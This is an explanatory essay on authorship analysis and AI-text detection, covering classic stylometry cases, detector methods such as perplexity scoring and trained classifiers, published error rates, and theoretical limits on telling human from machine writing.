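# Authorship analysis of human and AI writing: uses, risks and limits

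## What authorship analysis is and which questions it can be asked

Authorship analysis is the practice of inferring from a text who or what wrote it, or at least something about the writer, such as their region or trade. Lawyers, police forces and universities have asked linguists to examine suicide notes, anonymous letters, text messages, confessions that suspects later disowned, and student essays that looked copied. The forensic linguist Tim Grant (2022), in *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis*, prefers this broad name to "authorship attribution" because many such analyses neither try to name a person nor end up naming one. A linguist might show only that two anonymous letters probably have the same writer, or that a confession contains police phrasing.

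### Idiolect and stylometry

Authorship analysis relies on the idea of an idiolect, one person's particular way of using a language. Speakers of English share the same words but settle into different habits, many of them too ordinary to notice. Patrick Juola (2013), in *Rowling and "Galbraith"*, gives the example of a salad fork, which may lie "on", "at" or "to" the left of the plate. All three phrases describe the same position, but each writer tends to stick to one.

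Coulthard, a linguist who gave evidence in several British appeals over disputed confessions, thinks the metaphor of a "linguistic fingerprint" is misleading (*Author Identification, Idiolect and Linguistic Uniqueness*, 2004). A finger leaves the same complete pattern every time, whereas even a long text contains only part of its writer's idiolect, or individual way of using language, and a person who tells the same story twice will choose different words. Johnson and Wright, in *Identifying idiolect in forensic authorship attribution*, report a growing concern in their field that idiolect itself is hard to substantiate with data and too abstract for practical use.

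Stylometry, the measurement of writing style, is the most common method of authorship analysis. Its standard example is *The Federalist*, 77 newspaper essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the US Constitution. Hamilton and Madison each claimed to have written the same 12 essays. Both men wrote in the same ornate style, and their sentences averaged 34.55 and 34.59 words, so sentence length could not tell them apart.

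The statisticians Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, counted words instead. They excluded words that depend on the topic, since an essay on armies will contain "war" more often than an essay on voting, whoever writes it. The remaining words were mostly filler words such as "upon", which Hamilton used about three times in every thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand. The final analysis combined 30 words, and the more cautious version of the model attributed all 98 texts of known authorship correctly. This result somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because the word rates came from the same texts, and Mosteller and Wallace expected weaker results on new material. Still, the analysis favored Madison for all 12 disputed essays. The evidence was weakest for No. 55, where they put the odds at 80 to 1 after allowing for their approximations.

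The word counts did not rule out that Hamilton drafted the essays and Madison heavily revised them. Mosteller and Wallace thought this unlikely, partly on historical grounds and partly because Madison would have had to change an enormous amount to make the frequencies of so many small words match his own.

In a second, more recent example, a reporter at the *Sunday Times* followed up an anonymous tip on Twitter in July 2013 by asking Juola whether J. K. Rowling had written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel by an unknown "Robert Galbraith". Juola cut the book into 11 sections and compared each one with a novel by Rowling and with novels by three other British women crime writers, Ruth Rendell, P. D. James and Val McDermid. He made four comparisons, each using a different feature of the text, and the results disagreed. Nine sections were closest to Rowling in their pairs of adjacent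 words, but eight were closest to McDermid in their sequences of four characters. The sections were split between Rowling and James on word lengths, and among all four candidates on the hundred most common words. Only Rowling came first or second in all four comparisons.

Juola reasoned that a novelist who had not written the book would have an even chance of landing in the top half on any one comparison, and so one chance in 16 of doing it on all four. This assumes the four comparisons are independent, which he called handwaving. Four counts taken from the same pages surely overlap, so the true chance is probably higher. Juola also had good reasons to suspect Rowling beforehand. In his Scientific American article, *How a Computer Program Helped Show J.K. Rowling write A Cuckoo’s Calling*, he mentions that Rowling and Galbraith shared an agent and an editor, and that the book was oddly accomplished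 for a first novel. Juola did not regard the result as proof, but it was enough for the newspaper to ask Rowling's agent, and Rowling confirmed within a day that she had written the book.

### Why language models reopened the subject

Investigators in both cases assumed that a person had written the text and only had to work out which one. That assumption was safe until machines could write fluently. The release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 gave the public such a machine, and within two months it had more than 100 million monthly users. A fluent essay is no longer decent evidence that a literate person spent time on it.

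Language models also complicate the older methods. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, points out that writers can now have a model do part of the writing, mask their own style, or imitate someone else's. An analyst who compares a disputed letter with a suspect's emails therefore can't assume that either was written by one person without help.

### Five questions

"Who wrote this?" now covers at least five different questions. Huang, Chen and Shu (2024), in *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs*, sort the field into four problems and treat verification as a close relative. Counting verification separately gives this list:

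1. Did this known person write it? This is authorship verification. The analyst compares the disputed text with known writings, meaning texts that the person certainly wrote.
2. Which person wrote it? This is authorship attribution, whether from a list of candidates or with no list at all.
3. Did a human or a machine write it? This is detection, and a detector is any program that labels a text as human-written or AI-written, including a general language model that a user simply asks.
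4. Which model wrote it? This is model attribution, and the answer may be a particular model or only the laboratory behind it.
5. Who contributed what? This arises with mixed texts, to which both a person and a model contributed ideas or words.

Attribution from a fixed list always produces a nearest candidate, so if a fifth novelist had written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, one of Juola's four candidates would still have come out closest. Verification has no such list, and Grant considers it harder for that reason. There is no principled threshold for how similar two texts must be before an analyst may conclude that one person wrote both.

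Mixed texts add a further difficulty because "writing" covers both having something to say and finding the words for it. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, separate a document's ideas from its prose. Each can come from a person or a model, which gives four combinations. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, instead distinguish degrees of model involvement, so that polishing a text's surface counts differently from changing its structure. For peer reviews of scientific papers, *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes attributing each insight in the review to the human, the AI or both.

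### One essay, several answers

Suppose a student, Anna, hands in a history essay that doesn't sound like her. Her teacher has her earlier essays and a detector, but doesn't know how the new essay was written. Here are five possibilities.

| What happened | Did Anna write the wording? | Human or machine wording? | Whose ideas? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna wrote it alone after a summer of reading historians | Yes | Human | Anna's |
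| Her older brother wrote it | No | Human | Her brother's |
| A chatbot wrote it from the essay title | No | Machine | The chatbot's |
| Anna drafted it and a chatbot rewrote every sentence | Mostly not | Machine | Anna's |
| A chatbot supplied the argument and Anna wrote it up | Yes | Human | The chatbot's |

The teacher's observation fits every row of the table, though it fits the last one least well. If the brother wrote the essay, Anna cheated, but a perfect detector will still label it human-written. If a chatbot supplied the argument, a comparison with her earlier essays and a detector that judges only wording may both find nothing suspicious, even though some schools would object to this kind of help. Two sound detectors may label the rewritten draft differently. The benchmarks that Desai and colleagues used count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, however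 light the edit, whereas the commercial detector Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only once the editing passes a certain threshold. The question of which model wrote the essay has an answer only in the two rows where a machine produced the wording.

So "not in her usual style" means that the essay differs from Anna's known writings by more than the teacher expected, not that AI wrote it. People's writing varies for many reasons. Juola notes that a letter to a cousin and an article for a scientific journal use different vocabularies even when one person writes both. A new subject, a good tutor or a few weeks spent imitating an admired author could also change the style of a school essay. To conclude that a machine wrote it, the teacher needs evidence that favours a machine over the brother, the tutor and Anna writing better than usual. The teacher could also make the opposite mistake,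 since a chatbot given Anna's old essays may produce something that sounds like her.

### Measuring the errors

Any method for answering these questions will sometimes be wrong, and two figures are usually used to describe a detector's errors. A detector flags a text when it labels it as AI-written, rightly or wrongly. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags, and recall is the share of AI-written texts that it flags. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, for instance, Google's model Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one of 9,687 English texts by human writers, a false positive rate of about 0.01%, and its recall on fully AI-generated texts was 97%. The two figures need to be read together, because a program that flagged every text would have perfect recall but a false positive rate of 100%.

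Testers measure both figures on texts whose origin they already know. A teacher with a flagged essay doesn't know its origin, and the chance that the flag is right depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of texts in the group that are AI-written. Among school essays from 2015 the base rate is effectively zero, so every flag is a mistake, however good the detector.

The likelihood ratio connects the two positions. It is the number of times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is. For a flag, with "AI-written" and "human-written" as the hypotheses, it equals recall divided by the false positive rate. In a court case, as Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, set it out, the hypotheses may be that the candidate wrote the disputed document and that the candidate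 did not. The rule for using the ratio is short:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are another way of writing probabilities, so odds of 3 to 1 mean a probability of 75%. Prior odds describe what someone believes before seeing the evidence, and posterior odds describe what they believe afterwards.

Mosteller and Wallace illustrate the rule with the word "also". Suppose that Hamilton used it 0.25 times per thousand words and Madison 0.5 times, and that a disputed essay of 2,000 words contains it four times. Under their simple model of word counts, the probability of four uses is 0.0153 if Madison wrote the essay and 0.00158 if Hamilton did, a likelihood ratio of about 10 in Madison's favour. A reader who began with no opinion should now favour Madison at about 10 to 1, while a historian who began at 999 to 1 for Hamilton should still favour Hamilton at about 100 to 1. Both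 are reasoning correctly from the same evidence. Counting other words too could change the historian's mind, because the ratios for independent words multiply, and 30 unremarkable words can together outweigh a strong prior opinion.

The Galbraith case fits the same rule. If a novel by Rowling was certain to place her in the top half on all four comparisons, Juola's one chance in 16 gives a likelihood ratio of 16. For a novelist picked at random from the thousands at work, the odds of authorship would still be low. But combined with a tip and the agent and editor that Rowling and Galbraith shared, the result easily justified a telephone call.

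A likelihood ratio depends on how common a habit is as well as on whether two texts share it. The verification method in *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) therefore uses both the similarity of the texts and how typical their features are of other writers. The ratio compares only the two hypotheses used to calculate it. If a detector flags Anna's essay, the flag is evidence about whether a human or a machine wrote it, but it has almost no bearing on whether Anna or her brother wrote it if the writer was human. A detector's false positive becomes a false accusation only when a person or an institution acts on it and accuses the writer of using AI.

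People who agree on all of this still hold roughly four views about what to do with a disputed text. One is that detectors are now accurate enough to use, at least on ordinary English prose. Another is that a finished text can't prove who wrote it, since a person and a model can produce the same words. Many forensic linguists would instead compare the disputed text with the person's known writings and report how strongly the comparison favours one hypothesis over its rival. The fourth view is that anyone who has to judge should rely on process records (drafts, notes, timestamps and keystroke logs) rather than style.

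## The view that AI detectors are now accurate enough to use

Detectors earned a poor reputation in 2023, when researchers and journalists found that several often labelled human writing as AI-written. People who want to rely on detectors today say that the tools have changed since then, and that the best ones catch nearly all fully AI-written English prose and almost never flag human writing. Owen (2026), in *For now we do live in a world where it is possible*, quotes Brunella Tipismana Urbano, who said in a comment on disputes over AI in literature that denying that most AI text is detectable "is like denying that we have technologies like airplanes, computers or vaccines".

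People who hold this view include several computer scientists at the University of Maryland, the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas at the University of Chicago, and the companies that sell detectors. They mostly care more about false positives than about missed AI text. Desai and colleagues, whose team is largely from Maryland, regard a false accusation as far worse than missing an AI text, so they consider a near-zero false positive rate essential for any serious detector.

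Some institutions already act on this view. The position paper track of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, asked for submissions "substantially written by human authors". According to *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (2026), the organisers rejected without review the 18% of papers that the detector Pangram labelled as fully AI-generated, and began questioning those who submitted another 13%.

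### Measuring how predictable a text is

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word, based on the words so far, and then picking one, usually a likely one. Early detectors ran a finished text through a language model and recorded the probability it gave each word. Machine-written text tends to contain fewer unlikely words than human writing does.

The usual summary of these probabilities is perplexity. For a text of n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formula is:

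perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a phrase has three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, as if the model had chosen each time among four equally likely words. Replacing the last word with one that had a probability of 1/1,000 raises the perplexity to 20. Some detectors also measured burstiness. Bradley Emi, the chief technology officer of Pangram Labs, defines it in *Yes, AI detection can be accurate* as the change in perplexity over the course of a document.

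These measures can help distinguish AI writing from human writing. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to compute the perplexity of essays written for two questions from the GRE, a US admissions test for graduate study. Hao trained a simple classifier for each of several GPT models, up to GPT-5, using the perplexity of the whole essay and its spread across sentences. Each classifier separated its own model's essays from human essays very well. However, the test conditions were favorable, with only two essay questions and 100 human essays in the test set.

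Outside such conditions, a plain perplexity test is easy to fool. A chatbot asked to write a sea shanty about value-added tax will use improbable words, and a detector without access to the request may classify the result as human. The test is also liable to flag the opening of the US Constitution as AI-written, because the training data contain so many copies that a language model predicts it almost perfectly.

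DetectGPT, which researchers at Stanford published in 2023, avoids judging a passage by its perplexity alone. It compares the passage with altered copies of itself, which a second model makes by replacing some of the phrases. The detector then computes:

score = log p(passage) − average of log p(altered copies)

Here p is the probability that the language model assigns to the whole text. A machine-written passage consists of words that are highly probable under the model, so nearly any change lowers p and the score is high. Changes to a human passage sometimes raise p and sometimes lower it, so the score is closer to zero. A later version, Fast-DetectGPT, generates the alternatives with less computation.

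Binoculars (2024) uses two language models to account for unusual texts, such as a sea shanty about tax. It computes the text's perplexity under the first model, then divides that by how surprising the second model's predictions would be to the first at the same points. Every plausible continuation of such a shanty is rather surprising, so a high perplexity no longer counts as a sign of a human writer.

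These methods need no training on examples of AI writing, but they have performed poorly in later tests. Tufts, Zhao and Li, in *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, tested seven detectors, including Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, on subjects and models that were new to them. Recall was poor at a low false positive rate, and moderate effort in prompting was enough to evade detection. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, compared Pangram with its competitors and left DetectGPT out of most of the results because it performed so badly.

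### Classifiers that learn from examples

Most commercial detectors are now neural networks trained to label texts already known to be human-written or AI-written. The makers don't specify which features the network should use. As Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *IdeaLens*, the training examples are easy to get, because the human ones can come from before ChatGPT and a model can write the AI ones on demand.

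If the human texts used for training are mostly news and the AI texts are mostly answers to homework questions, the network may learn to tell news from homework instead of human writing from AI writing. To avoid this, Emi and Spero paired human texts with "mirrors", which are AI texts on the same subject and of similar length. After a round of training, they ran the network over a large stock of human writing, made a mirror for each text it wrongly flagged, and trained it again on the flagged texts and their mirrors. This concentrates the training on the human writing that looks most like AI writing, which is where false accusations would come from.

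Pangram divides a document into segments, estimates the probability that each is AI-written, and combines these estimates into an overall score and label. The label depends on a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false positives but more missed AI text, so any claim about a detector's accuracy holds only for a particular setting. Measured accuracy also depends on whether in-between labels such as "mixed" count as AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and its rival GPTZero on application essays from before ChatGPT, and both had very low false positive rates when only the "AI" label counted. Pangram's rate was much higher when "mixed" also counted as AI. GPTZero's rate rose by an order of magnitude when "mixed" counted and the required confidence was also relaxed.

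Jabarian and Imas published the best-known outside comparison in August 2025. They used a corpus of 1,992 passages from news, blogs, consumer reviews, novels, restaurant reviews and résumés. They matched the human texts with texts from four then-current models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They ran Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and a free detector built on the open model RoBERTa at different thresholds, and put AI texts through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites them to escape detection.

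Three of the four detectors wrongly flagged about 2% of human texts or fewer, and Pangram made almost no mistakes, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. The economists also estimated that Pangram gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text 100% of the time for most models and types of writing, and never less than 99.8% of the time.

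"Artificial Writing and Automated Detection" suggests that an institution should decide what rate of false positives it can tolerate before choosing a tool and a threshold. With a cap of 0.5%, Pangram was the only one of the four detectors tested that still caught AI text reliably. This seems a better way to choose a detector than comparing overall accuracy, since a newspaper checking its freelancers and a school that may expel a student can tolerate different rates of false positives.

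GPTZero objected that the economists had read the wrong field in its software's output. In its own rerun on the same benchmark, GPTZero scored 99.5%, Pangram 99.1% and Originality.ai 85%. In Pangram's 2024 report, GPTZero missed 10% of AI texts and Originality.ai flagged 9% of human ones. The ranking evidently depends on who runs the test, and the products change too quickly for any ranking to last. Still, GPTZero competes with Pangram and scored it above 99%, which is decent evidence that Pangram performs well on this kind of text.

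Pangram's *AI Detector* page claims "99.9%+ accuracy" and cites the universities of Maryland and Chicago. The Chicago figures closest to that number measure how well the scores rank texts, not accuracy, which is the share of labels that are right at a given threshold.

*Synthetic Sources?*, a 2026 audit of the pages that AI search engines cite, also gives some support to this view. It tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts from before 2022 and on AI texts the researchers generated, and neither detector made a mistake. But 200 human texts are too few to establish a very low false positive rate. A detector that wrongly flagged 1.5% of human writing would still pass such a test with no errors about one time in twenty.

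The two products agree less outside benchmark tests. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), researchers ran GPTZero on 500 articles that an earlier version of Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero disagreed on 118, including 108 that it labelled human and Pangram had labelled AI. Nobody knows which labels were correct. The benchmark results make it likelier that GPTZero missed a good number of AI articles than that Pangram was wrong about a fifth of the articles it labelled AI. But this inference applies results from texts of known origin to texts of unknown origin, as every real use of a detector must.

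### People as detectors

If AI prose has a recognisable style, some readers should recognise it too. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer hired people to read 300 English non-fiction articles, label each as human or AI-written, and explain each decision in a paragraph. The AI articles came from GPT-4o, Claude and o1, and the researchers had some paraphrased or "humanized" to make the task harder.

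Readers who seldom used language models did little better than guessing. Those who often used them for writing did very well without training. The majority vote of five such readers was wrong on one of the 300 articles, and it beat most of the automatic detectors in the comparison. These readers relied heavily on words that models overuse, but they also mentioned formality, clarity and a lack of originality.

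GPTZero complains that the paper does not state which version of its detector the researchers used (a January 2025 version, according to the raw data) and gives no versions for the other detectors. This complaint is fair, and it weakens the comparison with software but not the finding about readers. A more serious limit for schools is that the result came from a panel of five people voting together, so it does not show that one teacher with a strong hunch would be as accurate. A teacher who rarely uses chatbots resembles the readers who were close to guessing.

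### Asking a general model

The simplest way to check for AI writing is to ask a chatbot "Did an AI write this?" For years this was a bad method. As late as March 2026, Hao called it "highly unreliable", with high rates of both false positives and false negatives, and the evidence up to then supported that judgement.

Desai and colleagues tracked the change in accuracy by giving the same 860 documents to 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026. GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly identified who wrote the prose 55% of the time, slightly better than chance. GPT-5.2, from 2025, reached 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, reached 94%. These figures average over four combinations of human and AI ideas and prose, including human drafts that a model had only lightly polished. The polished drafts account for most of the remaining mistakes. Fable 5.2 made no mistakes on texts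 that were entirely human. Across the 61 models that had a general capability score, accuracy and capability had a correlation of 0.94.

Nobody trained these models specifically as detectors. Desai and colleagues suggest that the models can recognize AI writing partly because they now learn from a web that contains so much of it. By one estimate, AI produced 31% of the quality-filtered web text from August 2026.

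The procedure is easy to copy. Each model received one document and a fixed prompt, with no web access, reference texts or special training. The prompt asked it to list the text's main features, quote a passage for each, and state whether the feature pointed to a human or an AI and how strongly. The model then had to weigh the evidence and estimate the share of the prose that AI had produced, from 0 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as AI-written. Asking for the observations before the estimate raised accuracy.

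Different models' explanations for the same text mostly listed the same evidence, such as hedged assertions as a sign of AI prose. A trained classifier like Pangram produces no comparable explanation. A teacher can check these explanations against the essay, but even when an explanation is plausible, the features it lists may not have produced the verdict.

*AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, from the model evaluation company Vals AI, summarises a separate test from September 2026. The company collected 247 human documents that had never been public, so no model could have trained on them. It then had AI rewrite each one with prompts meant to keep the author's voice, and checked that more than half of the original word sequence had changed. Claude Opus 5.5 reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy rates for human and AI texts) of 98.38%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 95.75%.

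With two groups of equal size, those scores come to 8 and 21 mistakes in 494 documents. The result is impressive, because the AI versions imitated a particular person, which makes this test harder than most. But it doesn't show that false positives are near zero. If all eight of Opus 5.5's mistakes were human texts labelled as AI, its false positive rate would be above 3%.

### The December 2026 results and their limits

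The strongest evidence for low false positive rates comes from Desai and colleagues, who tested detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 public benchmarks of peer reviews, student essays, news, fiction, academic writing and web text. Pangram 4.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon each detected 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of the 9,687 human texts, Carbon wrongly flagged one and Pangram flagged none.

Pangram made no errors on 9,687 texts, but by the same reasoning as for the sample of 200, its true error rate on such texts could be as high as about 0.03%, or roughly one in 3,200. Desai and colleagues say that errors this rare do not allow a firm ranking of the detectors. Still, both zero and 0.03% are far below the 9% that Emi and Spero measured for a commercial product in 2024.

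One of the paper's authors, Emi, works for Pangram Labs, and the company gave the project free credits. That is a reason for care, but the main finding, that general models now match Pangram's product, does not favor the company. At standard prices, GPT-6.1 Sol costs $27 per thousand documents, while Pangram 4.1 costs $376. The connection matters more where Pangram's labels are treated as correct, as in the paper's test on recent news.

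The figure also depends on the choice of human texts, all 9,687 of which are in English. Desai and colleagues left out every non-English text because they suspected that some had been machine-translated, and they dropped web pages with AI-written summaries attached. Both decisions are defensible, since a text partly written by a machine can't be used to test for false positives. But because the sample is only in English, the figure is not evidence about students who write in Portuguese or Korean. It may also differ among groups of people who write in English.

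The average document had 751 words, about three double-spaced pages. Shorter texts give a detector less evidence, so the near-zero rate may not hold for a two-paragraph homework answer.

Because the benchmarks are public, the models might have seen the answers during training. Desai and colleagues tested this in several ways, including on 200 stories from after the models' training data ended, where accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. They also worried that models were using dates as a shortcut, since a text from 2015 can't be AI-written. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Opus 5.5 cited a date as evidence that the text was older than language models. But when the researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents, the leading models changed at most four verdicts on any question, no more than when given the same prompt twice.

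The results on recent news articles are less reassuring. On 1,000 articles that appeared after all the models had been released, the models agreed with Pangram's labels 93% to 98% of the time. Carbon flagged about four (0.5%) of the 812 articles that Pangram had labelled human, and some other models flagged up to 5%. Carbon's rate on the older benchmarks had been about 0.01%.

There are two explanations, and the data can't separate them. The detectors may be worse on new writing, perhaps because people have begun to pick up AI phrasing. Or AI may have written some of those articles without Pangram detecting it. Newspapers do use AI without saying so, and Desai and colleagues note that newer models, with unfamiliar writing patterns, could have produced some of the text. Either way, the most convincing false positive rates come from writing that is several years old, because only that writing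 is almost certainly human. Those rates may not hold for the recent essays a teacher has to judge in December 2026.

### Texts that detectors miss

The sharpest disagreement with this view comes from people who tried to fool the detectors. In May 2026, researchers at the University of Florida's Florida Institute for Cybersecurity Research reported that a simple change to the language model left commercial detectors almost unable to tell AI text from human text. In the institute's own account (FICS, 2026), Patrick Traynor, a professor there, says the tools are not robust enough to decide cases in which "people's careers are on the line".

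So high recall on benchmarks mostly measures how well detectors identify text from people who don't try to hide their AI use. Opus 5.5 detected nearly all of Vals AI's rewrites, even though they were meant to keep the author's voice. This suggests the newest general models may be harder to evade. But asking a chatbot to keep someone's voice is a weaker way to evade detection than changing the model itself.

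People who hold this view can accept all this and keep their main claim, because missing AI text and flagging human text are different errors. If a detector's recall fell from 97% to 85% while its false positive rate stayed at 0.03%, the likelihood ratio of a flag would drop only from about 3,200 to about 2,800. A label of "human" would become much weaker evidence, dividing the odds that AI wrote the text by about 7 instead of about 33. A student who disguises a chatbot's work may well receive that label, so a school that treats it as proof of human authorship will mostly catch students who made no attempt at disguise.

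## The view that a finished text cannot prove who wrote it

Some critics would distrust AI detectors even if the tools made no mistakes on benchmarks. They argue that authorship is a fact about how a text was produced, and the finished text is only the result. If Anna and a chatbot both write "The war emptied the treasury", no one can tell from the words which of them wrote a particular copy.

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, compares a detector with the game that Alan Turing described in 1950. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to work out which is which. The interrogator can follow up a strange answer with another question, but someone checking a submitted essay has only the finished text and must infer from it how it was written. To be certain that AI wrote the essay, they would have to know that no human could have written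 it, which for ordinary prose Schnell calls "an audacious claim".

A finished text cannot show with certainty who wrote it, but few decisions need certainty. Mosteller and Wallace never ruled out Hamilton as the author of the disputed *Federalist* essays, yet the odds they calculated were still useful. How strong the evidence from a finished text can be depends on how much human and machine writing overlap.

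### The distance between human and machine writing

Suppose a question has only three possible answers, and people and chatbots choose among them with these probabilities:

| Answer | Person | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% |
| B | 30% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 40% |

The total variation distance (TV) between the two sources is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

TV = ½ × Σ |P_human(x) − P_AI(x)|

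The sum runs over every possible text x. Here it gives ½ × (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2. A TV of 0 means that people and chatbots produce every text with the same probability, and a TV of 1 means that no text could come from both.

A detector that flags only answer C has a recall of 40% and a false positive rate of 20%. If it flags both B and C, the figures are 70% and 50%. Either way, recall exceeds the false positive rate by 0.2, which is the TV, and no rule can produce a larger gap. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, applied this general fact to AI writing:

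recall ≤ false positive rate + TV

If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and AI text is 0.5, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% can catch at most 51% of AI texts. Catching 90% at the same false positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

A similar limit applies to AUROC, a common overall score for detectors. This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text, so guessing earns 0.5 and perfect separation earns 1. The name stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic, a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. Because the limit on recall holds at every threshold, it also limits the area:

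AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. If the TV is 0.5, the AUROC can be at most 0.875. Better engineering can bring a detector closer to this limit but can't raise it.

The theorem is sound, but the pessimistic conclusion also depends on TV shrinking as language models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues supported that premise with two experiments. In one, they trained small neural networks on an artificial language whose probabilities they knew exactly, and larger networks matched those probabilities more closely. In the other, they compared web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, after replacing each word with one of five group labels. The estimated TV was lower for larger versions of GPT-2. But the labels discard nearly everything a detector could use, so these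 estimates may be far below the true TV.

Later results suggest the opposite. TV is at least as large as the gap between a detector's recall and its false positive rate. In the December 2026 tests by Desai and colleagues, recall was 97% with almost no false positives, so TV was about 0.97 or more on those texts, many of them from models far more capable than GPT-2. One likely reason is that companies do not train chatbots simply to reproduce the whole range of human prose. Desai and colleagues cite several studies that found AI writing becoming more uniform.

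The prediction could still come true for a model trained to imitate particular writers, a case that Sadasivan and colleagues also had in mind. The altered model that evaded commercial detectors in the Florida experiment may be a step in that direction, although a better detector might have caught it.

### What longer texts add

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied a month later that detection is still possible when TV is small, because the distance grows with the amount of text. If the same hidden source answers the three-answer question repeatedly, choosing independently each time, TV is 0.2 for one answer, 0.28 for two and above 0.95 for a hundred. They show that the number of samples the best detector needs grows in proportion to 1/TV², so halving the TV for a single sample quadruples the number needed.

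The experiments fit the theory. Detectors that did little better than guessing on short passages reached an AUROC of about 0.9 on longer ones. Giving a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Paraphrasing the AI text lowered performance by about 15%, but it still improved with length.

Schnell sees no contradiction between the two papers. Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens as human and machine writing become more alike, while Chakraborty and colleagues describe how much evidence is needed to exploit any remaining difference. Extra text can't make the best possible detector worse, but its errors shrink towards zero only under further assumptions.

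Those assumptions fit a social media account with hundreds of posts better than they fit Anna's essay. The simplest version of the theory assumes independent samples, but the sentences of an essay depend on one another, and Chakraborty and colleagues calculate that this dependence increases the amount of text needed. The theory also assumes that all the text comes from a single source. If Anna took one paragraph from a chatbot and wrote the other six herself, adding more of her own writing would provide no more evidence about the chatbot's paragraph.

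Detectors work least well on short texts, such as brief homework answers. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, tested three detectors that rely on word probabilities, including Binoculars, on passages of 10 to 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). With the false positive rate held at about 5%, Binoculars caught 59% of AI passages at 200 tokens and 11% at 10 tokens, and the other two did worse. A fixed threshold is also unreliable on short passages, because an average over a few words varies more than an average over many. When Janga and Zhan set the Binoculars threshold on 200-token passages, again aiming at 5% false positives, it flagged 29% of 10-token human passages. They propose that a detector should give no verdict at lengths where it catches too few AI passages to be useful.

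Some newer detectors need less text. *SnapJudge* (2026), on detecting AI in mathematical and scientific writing, reports that its trained detectors caught more than 88% of AI prose passages under 100 words at a false positive rate of 0.1%. TV for those passages must therefore be at least 0.88, and much of the weakness that Janga and Zhan found must come from the older detectors. The commercial detector Pangram 4 still depended much more on passage length in the same test. No detector can reliably classify a one-sentence answer to a factual question, since people and chatbots will often choose the same words.

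### Whether a useful detector must flag innocent writers

Schnell points out that human writing is not the single source the argument has so far assumed, since a schoolchild in an exam, a novelist and a scientist working in a second language all write differently. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, concludes from this variation that any detector that judges a single submitted text and catches a useful share of AI writing must also flag some innocent students, however well it is engineered.

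The proof applies the recall limit to one student at a time. If a student's writing lies within distance δ of AI output, the false positive rate for that student is at least the detector's recall minus δ. If a share π of students write like this, then across the whole student body:

average false positive rate ≥ π × (recall − δ)

In Garland's example, 10% of students write within a distance of 0.05 of AI output and the detector has a recall of 80%. The average false positive rate is then at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 7.5%, or about 750 false flags if 10,000 students each submit one honest text. If a university requires that no student face a false positive rate above 1%, and the student closest to AI output is at a distance of 0.05, the detector's recall can't exceed 6%.

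The algebra is correct, so the conclusion depends on how many students write that much like a chatbot. Garland admits that nobody has measured this and calls the figures illustrative, but also defends them as plausible. That defence has two weaknesses.

Garland's argument starts from an estimate of the distance between AI text and human writing in general, and treats this as an upper limit on the distance for individual students in the overlapping group. But according to an inequality in the paper's appendix, the distance for a pooled group is at most the average distance of its members, so a group can look close to AI output while each member is further away. Garland also relies on a 2023 study in which seven detectors flagged, on average, 61% of English essays by non-native speakers. But a crude detector can confuse texts that a better one would separate, as Garland concedes elsewhere in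 the paper.

The newest measurements allow a rough check. If 10% of the human texts used by Desai and colleagues had come from writers within 0.05 of AI output, a detector with 97% recall should have flagged at least 9% of the texts, or nearly 900 of the 9,687, but Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Solving the inequality for π and allowing for chance shows that at most about one in 1,900 of those texts came from such writers.

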